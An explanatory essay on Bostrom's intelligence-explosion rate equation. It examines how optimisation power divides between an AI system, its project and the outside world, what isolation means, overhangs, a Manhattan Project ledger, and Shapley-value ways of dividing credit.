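# What the outside world contributes to an isolated AI project

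## What did Bostrom mean by the outside world's optimisation power?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which an AI system repeatedly improves its own design, using each gain in ability to make the next improvement, and quickly becomes far more capable than any human. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) quotes his argument that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid every person at all such activities could design even better machines.

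How fast an AI system improves depends partly on who does the improving. In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom built a simple model that divides the effort that goes into an AI system among the system itself, the project that builds it and the rest of the world. He added in an endnote that the world's share is about zero for a completely isolated project. Isolated here means that the project receives no continuing inputs from outside. A company that locks its AI in a secure building for safety but still buys chips and reads journals is not isolated in this sense.

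### The rate equation

In chapter 4, Bostrom asks how long a machine would take to get from roughly human ability to "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellectual capacity of present-day humanity. He calls this the takeoff. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The takeoff starts at what he calls the human baseline, the abilities of a representative adult with access to the information sources and technological aids of a developed country. This baseline therefore already includes much that the outside world supplies.

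To analyse the speed of the takeoff he writes:

dI/dt = O / R

I is the system's intelligence, and dI/dt is how fast it is rising at a given moment. O is optimisation power, the work going into making the system more intelligent. Bostrom describes it as "quality-weighted design effort", meaning that skilled work counts for more than clumsy work. R is recalcitrance, or how much the system resists improvement. With the other quantity held fixed, doubling O doubles dI/dt and doubling R halves it.

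None of the three quantities has a unit. Bostrom calls the expression "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to measure them. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of the book's argument, Benthall (2017) regrets the missing units but still finds the model useful for making intuitions explicit. Ord describes measuring intelligence as an extremely thorny issue and notes that some recent models avoid it by tracking an AI's computational efficiency instead.

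Bostrom says we could estimate recalcitrance by observing how much design effort goes into a system and dividing that by how fast the system improves. But if we find recalcitrance this way, the equation will always be true. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes on the chapter from 2014, therefore marks this premise of the argument as true by definition. Only the claims about how optimisation power and recalcitrance will behave could turn out false.

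Bostrom expects no single pattern for recalcitrance (R). People often make the easiest improvements first, so later ones are harder and recalcitrance rises. It falls when some improvements make others easier. He compares the process to a jigsaw puzzle, where the corners and edges go quickly, the middle is slow, and the last pieces are easy again because few places remain. (Benthall is mistaken in stating that Bostrom never mentions recalcitrance rising with intelligence, since the jigsaw passage comes directly after the equation.) Bostrom thinks recalcitrance could well be low near the human baseline, partly because of overhangs, meaning existing hardware or written knowledge that a newly capable system could exploit quickly. He concedes that nobody yet knows the shape of the curve in that region.

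### Whose effort counts

In a box on the mathematics of the takeoff, Bostrom splits the numerator into a sum:

O = O_system + O_project + O_world

O_system is the effort the AI puts into improving itself. O_project is the effort of its builders, along with their tools. O_world is what everybody else contributes. Bostrom's example is a "seed AI", a first system with some capacity to redesign itself. It might improve through its own efforts, those of its programmers, and perhaps the wider research community's continuing advances in semiconductors, computer science and related fields.

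In note 19 to the chapter, Bostrom defines O_world as the part of the world's optimisation power "that is applied to improving the system in question", which is much narrower than the research capacity of the whole planet. In the main text he speaks instead of outside work that the project can appropriate and use, which is a wider test. A chip engineer who has never heard of the project is not, in the ordinary sense, applying any effort to its AI, yet the project can buy the chip. Bostrom lists semiconductor advances among his examples, so he must intend the wider test. Outside work counts if it reaches the system, whatever its author had in mind, so work that stays in a rival's laboratory does not count.

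A small project can therefore apply more optimisation power to its AI than a much larger outside world does. Bostrom's unusual case is the Manhattan Project, which brought so many of the best physicists to Los Alamos that it had more relevant capability than everyone else combined. More commonly, a project has only a small fraction of the world's talent. Even then, O_project may exceed O_world, because most outside researchers are working on other things. Suppose, for illustration, that a project employs 300 researchers and 30,000 equally skilled researchers work elsewhere. If one hour in 200 of the outsiders' work yields something the project can use, the world contributes the equivalent of 150 researchers, half of what the project supplies for itself, despite having a hundred times as many. A low O_world is therefore weak evidence that the outside world lacks knowledge or ability.

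### The two phases and the crossover

Bostrom divides the takeoff into two phases. In the opening phase the system has reached the human baseline and may already be doing some work on itself, but most of the optimisation power still comes from outside the system. "Outside" here takes in the project's own engineers as well as the rest of the world. The later phase begins if the system becomes so capable that it supplies most of the effort itself. He calls the boundary the crossover and writes it as an inequality:

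O_system > O_project + O_world

He adds that this should hold across all significant dimensions of improvement. On a strict reading, a system that wrote all of its own code but relied on other people for better hardware would not clearly have reached the crossover. The crossover need not have a precise date. In note 1, he allows for an interval during which the system gradually overtakes the human team on one kind of task after another. He defines the system's own effort broadly. An AI that designs a successor counts as improving itself in the model, and two AIs that improve each other can be treated as parts of one larger system.

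Benthall's version of the model makes it easy to see why growth should change at this point. He lets the system contribute αI, an amount in proportion to its intelligence, and lumps the project and the world together as a constant, β. With a constant recalcitrance k, the equation becomes:

dI/dt = (αI + β) / k

While the system is weak, αI is tiny beside β, the effort people supply, so intelligence rises at a nearly steady rate of β/k. When αI equals β, total effort and the rate of growth are both double what people alone would produce. Far beyond that point, β scarcely matters and the equation approaches dI/dt = αI/k. Growth is then exponential, because the effort going into further gains rises in proportion to intelligence. Bostrom's simplest illustration is this limiting case. He ignores outside effort, sets O_system equal to I, and obtains I = A·e^(t/k), where A is the starting level.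 He thinks the doubling time could be a matter of seconds in some scenarios.

The crossover is the point where the system's feedback becomes the larger part of total optimisation power. The same equation holds before and after it, without a jump, which fits Bostrom's remark that the change may be gradual. The crossover does not guarantee an explosion. Benthall shows that if recalcitrance also rises linearly with intelligence, the rate of improvement settles towards a constant, and growth is linear. Bostrom claims only that explosive growth follows under a fairly wide range of recalcitrance curves, which is less than Benthall's paper suggests. A curve that rises as fast as the system's own contribution is outside that range.

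*Superintelligence 6* also defines the crossover as the point at which "the inputs to a project are mostly its own outputs". Its example is Google. If Google's employees spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching, making the search engine 10% faster saves them 0.05% of their time. The next round of improvements then arrives 1.0005 times as fast, a feedback effect too small for anyone to notice. The effect would be noticeable if employees relied on Google's products for so much of their lives that a 10% improvement in all of them made the employees nearly 10% more productive.

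The example is helpful, but this definition differs from Bostrom's. Bostrom compares the AI with everyone else, including the project's staff, whereas the reading-group version compares the project with the world, which makes a large difference for an isolated project. A project that supplies all of its own inputs starts out at the crossover on the reading-group version, as the notes observe of one such project in a small model. The same project could be far from the crossover on Bostrom's definition, because human engineers might still be doing almost all of the work.

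### Why outside effort should grow

Benthall simplifies by holding β constant. Bostrom also holds outside effort roughly constant in a worked example, but he expects both human terms to grow during the opening phase if it lasts for any length of time. Once a system passes the human baseline, and perhaps before, the project looks promising and attracts investment. Its researchers work harder, and it hires more of them and buys more computing power. O_world may rise too, as the news draws people into machine intelligence generally and various powers scramble to take part. Bostrom thinks the increase could be especially large if human-level AI came as a surprise, since a small research project might then become the focus of intense effort around the world.

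Bostrom says O_world rises in this way only if the project's accomplishments are public, so a secret project doesn't benefit. Some of the new effort will go to competitors, and by the definition of O_world, that effort counts only to the extent that its results reach the project. In note 21, he adds that investors must not already know that recalcitrance is so high that their money would be wasted.

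Attention plausibly brings effort, but it is less clear how much progress that effort produces. The reading-group notes offer a rough check. Funding for renewable energy in the OECD countries rose steeply in the early 1980s, after the 1979 oil crisis, but the notes report surprisingly little relationship between the funding curves and various measures of technical progress, some of which were almost linear. This is a quick look at a single case, and funding is a poor measure of quality-weighted effort. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a surge of interest produces a surge in dI/dt. A comment below the notes adds that the optimisation power applied to particular projects rises all the time without any of them coming to rival the world as a source of useful inputs.

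### Isolation in notes 19 and 16

Bostrom defines O_world in the first of note 19's two sentences. In the second, he writes that O_world ≈ 0 for a completely isolated project, one that receives "no significant ongoing support from the external world". He adds that even such a project must have started with resources, such as computers, scientific concepts and educated personnel, which derive from the entire world economy and many centuries of development.

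Optimisation power includes only "ongoing" effort, not the work that people did last year or last century. The left-hand side of the rate equation is a speed at a given moment, so the effort on the right must also be effort at that moment. Optimisation power resembles power in physics, which is the rate of doing work.

Suppose forty engineers move into a sealed facility on 1 January with ten thousand processors and a complete scientific library. Their work in January counts towards O_project, although universities elsewhere trained them. The people who made the processors finished in December, so O_world is zero. If a truck delivers a better processor in March, O_world becomes positive again, at least for as long as Bostrom would call the support significant (he gives no threshold). These results depend heavily on when the accounting starts. If it had started two years earlier, when the engineers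 were still buying equipment and reading new papers, some of the same processors and papers would have counted as contributions from the world instead of as part of the project's initial endowment.

A sealed project also loses some of the growth that Bostrom expects in O_project. He expects promising projects to hire researchers and buy computers, and a sealed facility can do neither without reopening.

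In note 16, attached to his remark about outside work that a project can appropriate, Bostrom says that a project that develops slowly enough can use whatever the world achieves in the meantime, such as advances in computer science at universities or better hardware from the semiconductor industry. This progress may arrive at the same rate for a slow project as for a fast one, but the slow project benefits for longer. A project can use several generations of new chips during a twenty-year takeoff, but none during a takeoff that lasts a week. It follows, though Bostrom does not spell this out, that a project that finishes in days can be nearly isolated even if nothing cuts it off from the world, because the world has little time to contribute.

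Bostrom chose to exclude past work here, though he counts it elsewhere in the book. Chapter 3 deals with collective intelligence, the problem-solving capacity of many minds together, and in note 13 to that chapter he considers small groups that have lived apart from everyone else. He says such a group may still benefit from a language and tools that a much larger population developed before the separation. Even a group that had always been isolated might belong to a larger collective intelligence that includes all its ancestral generations. Chapter 4's measure excludes both earlier generations and living people whose contributions came before the project was isolated. The forty engineers in their sealed facility could owe their processors, their mathematics and their entire education to other people, and the world's contribution in Bostrom's equation would still be zero.

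## If an isolated project receives nothing, where do its abilities come from?

An isolated project's abilities come from what it had when the isolation began and from the work its staff and AI system do afterwards. What it had at the start is a stock, an amount that exists at a given moment, like a bank balance on 1 January. The outside world's help is a flow, an amount per unit of time, like monthly deposits. A project can be well equipped while O_world is zero, just as an account can hold a lot of money while receiving no deposits.

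Bostrom's rate equation deals only in flows. To find out how capable the system will be at some later date T, we have to add up its gains since a starting date t₀, and then add the level it had at the start. He does not write out this sum, but it follows directly from his equation:

I(T) = I(t₀) + ∫ (O_system + O_project + O_world) / R dt

The integral runs from t₀ to T, and O_world drops out of it if the project is isolated throughout. The project still has its resource endowment, which is the stock of computers, knowledge, data and trained people it holds at t₀. The endowment has no term of its own, but it affects the result through the starting level I(t₀), the size of O_project and the recalcitrance R.

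### Where each resource enters

Trained people add to O_project, and more skilled engineers add more. Computers also raise O_project, because engineers run experiments on them. The system itself runs on computers too, so faster machines can raise its starting level. Existing software raises the starting level if the project builds its system on it, as does data the system has already learned from. Data the system has not yet learned from lowers recalcitrance instead, because the project already has the material for an easy improvement.

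Published science is harder to classify. A textbook makes engineers more skilful, which suggests higher O_project, but it also saves them from repeating old experiments, which suggests lower recalcitrance (R). While the engineers do all the work, doubling O_project has the same effect on dI/dt as halving R. Neither quantity has a unit, so nobody could tell the two changes apart by watching the system improve.

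Money is useful mainly before the isolation begins. Bostrom expects computing power to scale roughly in line with funding in the short term, so twice the money would buy about twice as many computers. Once the project is isolated, any purchase from outside would count as an outside input, so money could only pay for what the people inside are willing to do.

Suppose, in invented units, that a system starts at level 40, its engineers supply 10 units of optimisation power a year, and recalcitrance is 1. After three years the system is at 40 + 30 = 70. With poorly trained engineers who supply only 5 units a year, it reaches 55. It also reaches 55 if the engineers are well trained but have so little data that recalcitrance is 2. If they are well trained and have enough data but start from an empty program at level 0, it reaches 30. O_world is zero in all four cases, so the differences come entirely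 from the endowment.

### The start date

The size of the endowment depends on the choice of t₀. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, a neural-network design that most of today's large language models use. If we set t₀ in 2016 for another company that adopted the transformer, the design came from outside after t₀ and belongs to O_world. If we set t₀ in 2018, it belongs to the endowment, and a company that sealed itself off on that date could keep using it with O_world at zero.

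Changing t₀ moves contributions between I(t₀) and the integral but leaves I(T) unchanged. The company's system in 2020 is equally good in both accounts. But someone who reads only the second account might conclude that the company managed without the outside world.

Bostrom's takeoff starts when the system reaches the human baseline, so that is one natural choice for t₀. For questions about isolation, the date on which outside inputs stop is more useful. A project might seal itself off in 2018 and reach the human baseline in 2030. Its staff's work during those twelve years would belong to O_project if t₀ is 2018, but would be part of the endowment, like the computers they had bought, if t₀ is 2030. Anyone who claims that a project did something alone should therefore give the date from which they are counting, because anything the project copied from its rivals before that date does not count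 against its independence.

We can also move the date back a very long way. In chapter 3, Bostrom observes that many distinctively human mental abilities are highly developed even in small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers, which suggests that not all of them depend on belonging to a large society. His note 13 qualifies this by adding that a band and its ancestors can work as a "feed-forward information processing system", in which earlier generations pass their results to later ones and nothing passes back.

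In the integral, including the ancestors means setting t₀ before the first of them. The endowment is then almost nothing, and the band's language and tools are the product of work done during the period. Chapters 3 and 4 are consistent about what isolated groups owe to other people, since they only use different starting times.

### Inheriting and self-improvement

A system counts as improving itself only if its own work after t₀ makes it more capable. Receiving an ability doesn't count. Suppose that engineers spend ten years building an AI and then copy it onto a second computer in one minute. The copy is as capable as the original as soon as it runs, though it has done no work. If we set t₀ at the moment the copy first runs, all of its ability is in I(t₀). If we set t₀ a minute earlier, its intelligence rises enormously within that minute, but the engineers supply the effort, so O_system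 is still zero.

An inheritance is also of little use to a recipient that cannot exploit it. Bostrom points out that chimpanzees and dolphins fall far short of humans in many human abilities, even after intensive training by human instructors. Their teachers can draw on the whole of human culture, but he argues that the animals lack the specific brain architecture that people have.

Bostrom gives an example that combines inheriting with self-improvement. TextRunner, a research project at the University of Washington, extracted information from 500 million web pages, although it did not understand them as a person would. Bostrom imagines a remote descendant that reads about as fast as TextRunner but with the understanding of a ten-year-old child. This system thinks much faster than an adult and remembers far more, but it knows much less, so on balance its ability is roughly human. Within a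 few weeks it has mastered everything in the Library of Congress. It now knows more than any person and is at least weakly superintelligent.

If the library is inside a sealed facility, the books are endowment. The work of reading them, connecting what they contain and finding uses for it is O_system. Suppose the system applies 5 units of effort a week for four weeks, and that with the books to hand its recalcitrance is 0.2. It gains 20 / 0.2 = 100 points. Without the books it would have to rediscover their contents by reasoning and experiment, and recalcitrance might be 20. The same effort would then gain it 1 point. With the books but no reader, O_system is zero and nobody gains anything. The 100 points therefore have two sources, and neither would have produced much without the other. (How to share out the credit for them is a separate problem.)

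Bostrom's measure includes only the reader's effort. During those four weeks, the system could supply nearly all of the optimisation power, as the crossover requires, while learning almost everything from other people's work. However, reading is only one dimension of improvement, so it might not be enough for the crossover. Once all the books had been read, recalcitrance would be 20, and the system would need a hundred times as much optimisation power to keep improving at its earlier pace.

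The system may have to do more of the work itself than the example suggests. Bostrom notes that it needs enough memory to hold what it reads. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* raises a stronger objection, that fast reading supplies theoretical knowledge, while real skill comes from practice, including setbacks and reflection on them. A system that had read every book on surgery would still have no experience of operating. If the commenter is right, the books lower recalcitrance by less than Bostrom supposes, and for some subjects the system would also need equipment and time for experiments.

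It also matters who organises the reading. The developers of a large language model, not the model itself, choose a large body of text, then write and run a program that adjusts the model until it predicts the text well. Most of the effort in this case therefore belongs to O_project. A model trained this way could end up with much of the same knowledge as Bostrom's reader without having improved itself.

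### Overhangs and Grace's objection

The library is an overhang of written knowledge, or content. Bostrom also describes hardware overhangs. When somebody first writes human-level software, there may already be enough computing power to run vast numbers of copies at great speed. A sealed facility with ten thousand processors has a hardware overhang if its system needs only one thousand, because it could run nine more copies at once.

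A project would have to obtain many of the resources that Bostrom mentions from outside. He estimates that a system that first runs on a personal computer could be scaled up by a factor of thousands for a million dollars, and that customised chips might add another factor of ten to a hundred. An isolated project can do neither unless it already has the machines or a chip factory. Similarly, a stored copy of the internet is part of the project's endowment, but a live connection to it is continuing support, even if the pages are old. For an isolated project, only the unused part of its own stock counts as an overhang.

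Bostrom thinks an algorithm overhang, in which somebody has already designed better methods that the system could adopt, is possible but less likely. In note 17 he mentions neural networks as an arguable case. They needed too much computation to work well when researchers first invented them, and the field largely set them aside until fast graphics processors made them practical. A project that had sealed itself off with neural networks and the old chips would have had an overhang it could not exploit without inventing better hardware itself.

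In *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace doubts that large overhangs will still exist when a system reaches human level. She expects developers to use every source of improvement they can find on the way there, and using these sources does not seem to require human-level intelligence. She asks why a system that can read at enormous speed would not already have read most of the internet while learning to read. If extra hardware is cheap and helpful, it would also be surprising if the project had not already bought a lot of it. Overhangs would matter greatly if an AI instead appeared at human level with all of them untouched.

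One reply is that a system's ability to use a resource may increase suddenly. Systems below human level may not really be able to read at all, or the right algorithm may be so unlike its predecessors that it achieves nothing until it suddenly works. Bostrom allows for this, because his claim about content covers an AI that had the material earlier but could not digest it. He also describes a system with two parts, one that uses specialised techniques and one that reasons generally. While the general reasoner is weaker, improving it adds nothing to overall performance. Once its answers become better than the specialised ones, every further improvement raises overall performance. A content overhang could build up before a system reaches a threshold like that.

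The person who offered this reply also saw that it relies on a sudden jump in ability, which the overhang cannot explain because the system can't use the overhang until after the jump. Another comment objects that Bostrom's two-part system shows only how low recalcitrance could be mistaken for high, since the general reasoner was improving quickly all along. A further reply to Grace is that a human-level system could earn or steal resources that were previously out of reach. The person who suggested this concedes that it would help a few people in a basement more than a large government project. It wouldn't help an isolated project at all, because anything earned or stolen outside would be an outside input.

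Grace's objection looks strong for content. Developers trained large language models on much of the public web when the models were still far below human level at most tasks, so this material will not be new to any later model. The reply still has some force, because a better system can often get more out of a text that a weaker one has already processed. For hardware, much depends on the project's size. Bostrom himself says that a program that already needs a supercomputer would be far more expensive to scale up than one running on a single personal computer.

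The dispute is about when a system uses the knowledge it inherits. If the engineers train it on the library before the project seals itself off, that knowledge is already part of I(t₀). If they train it on the library later, the knowledge lowers R instead. Other people produced the knowledge in both cases. But if Grace is right, little of it will be left to drive rapid gains after the system reaches human level, and further progress will depend mostly on new work.

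### A ledger for the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is Bostrom's example of a project that outweighed the rest of the world. It was also extremely secret. We can start counting what it received from outside in August 1942, by which time the US Army had taken over the work from civilian scientists.

Much of the thinking existed by then, and much of it was British. Dennis Fakley, a scientific adviser at the British Ministry of Defence, traces its development in *The British Mission* (1983). In early 1939, news of nuclear fission prompted ideas about an explosive chain reaction. In March 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both at Birmingham University, predicted that a fairly small mass of pure uranium-235 would support such a reaction, and they outlined how a weapon might assemble it. Britain's MAUD committee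 commissioned further research, which showed by the end of 1940 that industry could separate uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. An American review committee received copies of MAUD's July 1941 reports and reached very similar conclusions that November. President Roosevelt then ordered an all-out development programme.

Fakley might be inclined to emphasise the British part, but American sources agree about the early years. The historian David Kaiser says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The British Mission* that the British were ahead of the Americans in thinking about the implications of nuclear physics. British expertise came partly from abroad too. Piccolo (2023) records in *Los Alamos and the British Mission* that Frisch came to Britain from Austria and Peierls from Germany.

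| Item | Date | Place in accounts that start in August 1942 |
|---|---|---|
| News of nuclear fission | Early 1939 | Endowment |
| Frisch and Peierls's memorandum | March 1940 | Endowment |
| MAUD reports | July 1941 | Endowment |
| Work of the project's American staff | From August 1942 | O_project |
| British information on gaseous diffusion and heavy water | 1942–43 | O_world |
| British scientists at Berkeley (about 35) and Los Alamos (19) | From late 1943 | Outside support, which then adds to O_project |
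| Uranium ore and industrial contractors | Throughout | Continuing outside support |

If the project's start were dated to early 1940, the memorandum and the MAUD reports would count as part of O_world instead of the endowment. The project came closest to isolation between the middle of 1942 and August 1943. The Army's new security rules restricted the exchange of information with Britain so severely that, in Fakley's account, the only real traffic concerned gaseous diffusion (a process for enriching uranium) and the use of heavy water in reactors.

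Full cooperation resumed after Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) on 19 August. Its preamble states that the project might succeed sooner "if all available British and American brains and resources are pooled". This is weak evidence that the Americans needed help, because the British wrote the draft and badly wanted to be let back in. When the two sides exchanged progress reports, the scale of the American effort staggered the British. The estimated total cost already exceeded a billion dollars, while Britain was spending about half a million pounds in 1943, or roughly two million dollars at the wartime exchange rate. The first figure covers a whole project and the second a single year, but the gap is wide enough to support Bostrom's judgement about where the capability lay.

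The project's own staff did most of the work, and they had begun to consider implosion, a way of compressing the bomb's core with explosives, before the British reached Los Alamos. But James Tuck, one of the British scientists, suggested explosive lenses to make the implosion highly symmetrical. Frisch, also from the British group, led the Anglo-American team that first demonstrated the critical mass of uranium-235, the amount needed to sustain a chain reaction. Seven of the 19 British scientists at Los Alamos came to head a group or a section. Their daily work after they joined belonged to O_project, but the project could employ them only because another country had sent them.

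General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, acknowledged the British contribution but said the United States could have got along without it. Fakley says there is no objective way to measure it, and a Los Alamos historian whom Piccolo quotes thinks the British team mattered more than one would expect from its small size. If Groves was right, the British contribution may not have been "significant" in the sense of Bostrom's note 19. But the project also bought uranium ore from the Belgian Congo and relied on companies such as DuPont, which built the reactors that made its plutonium. We could count DuPont as part of the project, which would make O_project larger, but DuPont had suppliers too. Ore is not design effort, so it arguably adds nothing to optimisation power, but a project that needs regular deliveries of it is still receiving continuing support.

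The Manhattan Project was therefore not isolated in Bostrom's sense. Isolation concerns what enters a project, and a secret project can take in a great deal while limiting what leaves it. Secrecy can also reduce what a project receives, because partners tend to share less with people who withhold their own results, as the restrictions of 1942 show.

After the war, United States law prohibited Americans from helping Britain design weapons. Members of the British Mission lost access even to their own reports, as Piccolo notes, but they kept what they had learned. Britain built its own weapons with a much smaller programme. When the two countries resumed cooperation in 1958, they found that their weapons technology had developed in remarkably similar ways over the previous eleven years. Fakley credits the wartime collaboration with changing the course of the British programme, though some of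 the similarity may be due to the physics, which was the same for both.

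## Can credit be divided between the system, its project and the world?

Groves thought the United States could have built the atomic bomb without the British, while Fakley thought nobody could measure the British contribution objectively. Both could be right, because Groves was talking about what would have happened without them and Fakley about the size of their share in a joint effort.

Bostrom's sum, O_system + O_project + O_world, raises the same difficulty. We can use it only if we know which work to credit to each of the three, and if the three amounts add up. A few rules are enough to assign most of the work, but adding the amounts is harder.

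### Who is who

Since Bostrom counts designing a successor as self-improvement, the system is a series of programs. If version 3 of an AI designs version 4, version 3's work counts toward O_system, even though version 3 never got better. Without this rule, a company that replaced its AI every six months could never have a self-improving system, no matter how much of the design work its AIs did.

In note 20, Bostrom also allows two AIs that improve each other to count as one larger system. Suppose AIs A and B each spend 1 unit of effort improving themselves and 3 improving the other, and engineers spend 2 on each. If A is the system, it supplies 1 unit of the effort spent on improving it, and 5 come from elsewhere. If A and B together are the system, they supply 8 units and the engineers 4, so the pair is past the crossover.

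The rule needs a limit. Engineers improve an AI, and a good AI makes them more productive, so they fit the description in note 20 just as A and B do. So do chip designers who use the AI in their work. If we merged everyone who helps the AI and gets help from it, the system would include much of the world economy, and the crossover would be trivial because hardly anyone would be left outside. Bostrom can't want this, since he counts human programmers separately. A workable limit is to merge only AI systems that the project controls. A rival's AI that the project rents would then belong to O_world, which makes sense because the rival could withdraw it.

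Purchases are easier to classify if we count work under whoever does it, regardless of who pays. When a project buys new chips, the chip designers' current work belongs to O_world, as Bostrom's mention of the semiconductor industry suggests. The experiments that the project's engineers run on those chips belong to O_project. This fits Bostrom's remark that investment raises O_project, because money lets the engineers do more. Extra copies of an old chip, like the Manhattan Project's uranium ore, may add nothing to O_world, but a project that depends on them is not isolated.

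Workers hired from outside belong to O_project from their first day, since Bostrom puts programmers and engineers "employed within the project" on that side. They also bring new knowledge, so a project that keeps hiring is not isolated. A reasonable test for contractors is who directs their work. A freelancer who labels data to the project's instructions is part of the project, while a firm that sells the same dataset to anyone is part of the world. This classification does not affect the crossover, which compares the AI with the project and the world together.

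The hardest case is chips bought with money the AI earned. Suppose an AI earns a million dollars by writing software for customers, and its project spends the money on chips. The chips count under O_world rather than O_system, because the chip designers did the design work. If paying for work gave someone the credit for it, the investors who pay the engineers' salaries would get the credit for the engineering, and very little would be left in O_project. The AI's work for its customers improved their software, not the AI. If the AI also rewrote its own code to run well on the new chips, that work belongs to O_system.

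Still, the project needed both the AI's earnings and a chip industry to buy the chips. Both were necessary for the improvement, and we cannot tell how much of it to credit to each by listing who did which work.

### Testing the plus signs

Suppose an AI improves by 10 units a month when it and outsiders (everyone except the AI, including the project's own staff) both work on it. It would improve by 2 units a month if only the AI worked on it, by 4 if only outsiders did, and not at all if nobody did.

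If the two contributions only added up, the total would be 6 units. The other 4 of the 10 units come from the combination. Perhaps the AI proposes hundreds of designs and the engineers are good at spotting the few worth testing. Removing the outsiders reduces progress by 8 units, from 10 to 2, and removing the AI reduces it by 6, from 10 to 4. These losses sum to 14, more than the total of 10, because the 4 units from the combination are lost whichever party is removed and so are counted twice.

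The losses can also add up to less than the total output. If the AI could produce 9 units alone, the outsiders 8, and both together 10, removing the AI would lose 2 units and removing the outsiders would lose 1. These losses total only 3 because either party could do most of what the other does. A small loss from removing one party therefore doesn't show that it was doing little.

We could still add the contributions, as Bostrom does, if we let recalcitrance change. If the AI supplies 4 units of optimisation power, the outsiders supply 6, and recalcitrance is 1 when both are working, progress is 10, as required. When the AI works alone, its 4 units produce only 2 units of progress, so recalcitrance must be 2. When the outsiders work alone, their 6 units produce 4, so it must be 1.5. This fits all three cases, but it makes recalcitrance depend on who is working, whereas Bostrom meant it to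 describe how hard the system is to improve. We could also have assumed 5 units each, with recalcitrances of 2.5 when the AI works alone and 1.25 when the outsiders do. Both splits fit the progress figures, so we can't use those figures to decide which is correct.

### Averaging over every order

Game theorists have studied how to divide a joint product fairly. *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives an extreme case in which a group earns 1 if everybody takes part and nothing if anybody is missing. The group would lose the whole 1 if any member left, so it can't give every member the amount it would lose without them.

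The mathematician Lloyd Shapley's solution was to imagine the parties joining one at a time, note how much each adds on arrival, and average over all possible orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random", and he applies it to simple models of ownership, production and exchange. In symbols, party i's share is:

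φᵢ = Σ [(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

Here n is the number of parties, v(S) is what a group S can produce, |S| is the number of members in S, and the sum runs over every group that includes i. The fraction with the factorials is the probability that, in a random order, the other members of S are exactly the ones who arrive before i.

Two parties can join in two orders. If the AI joins first, it adds 2 and the outsiders then add 8. If the outsiders join first, they add 4 and the AI then adds 6. The AI's average contribution is (2 + 6) / 2 = 4 and the outsiders' is (8 + 4) / 2 = 6. Each party's share is what it could do alone plus half of the 4 units that come from the combination, so the shares sum to 10.

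Halving the extra is a reasonable choice. The *Shapley value* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics lists three conditions that only this rule meets. The shares must sum to what the contributing parties produce together, they must not depend on the parties' names, and when two games are added together, each party's share must be the sum of its shares in the two. But someone with other ideas of fairness could divide the 10 units in proportion to what each party can do alone, which gives the AI 33% instead of 40%, or in proportion to what would be lost without each party, which gives it 43%.

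The list of parties matters even more. The AI and the outsiders both need the resource endowment, which here means everything the project already held when the month began. Suppose we count it as a third party. Nobody can produce anything without it, and it produces nothing by itself. There are now six orders:

| Order of joining | AI adds | Outsiders add | Endowment adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, outsiders, endowment | 0 | 0 | 10 |
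| Outsiders, AI, endowment | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| AI, endowment, outsiders | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Outsiders, endowment, AI | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Endowment, AI, outsiders | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Endowment, outsiders, AI | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.3 |

The AI's share has fallen from 40% to 23%, although it does the same work and the system improves at the same rate. If we split the endowment into computers and knowledge and treat both as indispensable, the AI's share falls to 17%, and the two parts of the endowment together get 60%. We could go on to divide knowledge into mathematics, physics and programming, and there is no obvious place to stop.

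The endowment existed before any of the month's work began, so it is odd to imagine it arriving last. If we allow only the two orders in which it comes first, the AI gets 4, the outsiders get 6 and the endowment gets nothing, just as before we included the endowment. Bostrom's decision to leave earlier resources out of optimisation power therefore has the same effect as always putting the endowment first.

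### Bricks, mortar and forces

Biologists met this problem when they tried to divide human traits between genes and environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006), a reprint of a 1974 paper, the geneticist Richard Lewontin compares two ways of building a wall. If two men both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volumes of mortar and bricks. In the same way, he thinks nobody can say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment.

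Scientists often replace this question with one about differences, such as how much of the variation in height across a population goes with differences in genes and how much with differences in environment. They answer it with a method called analysis of variance. Lewontin objects that its results are local, because they depend on which genes and environments are common in the population.

The AI example shows how this could mislead. In an industry where every company has outside help but only half have a capable AI, the companies with the AI might progress at 10 units a month and the others at 4. All the variation would then be due to the AI. In another industry, where every company has the AI but only half have outside help, the rates would be 10 and 2, and all the variation would be due to the outside help. Yet the AI and the outside help work the same way in both industries. Similarly,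 if every AI company buys from the same chip manufacturer, the chips may explain none of the differences between the companies, though all of them would suffer if deliveries stopped.

Lewontin says that to predict what a change would do, we need the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for each combination of genes and environment. The four rates of progress in the AI example (10, 4, 2 and 0) are a small table of this kind. He also warns that studies covering a narrow range of environments usually severely underestimate how much the causes interact over the whole range. A company whose chip deliveries have only varied by a few per cent therefore has little evidence about what would happen if they fell to zero.

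Lewontin allows one exception, for additive causes, where each makes the same difference whatever the other is doing. The analysis of variance does describe how those causes work. If the AI had produced 4 units alone and the outsiders 6, their losses and their Shapley shares would also have been 4 and 6. These figures would agree only while we left the endowment out. If we included it as an indispensable third party, the Shapley shares would be 2 for the AI, 3 for the outsiders and 5 for the endowment.

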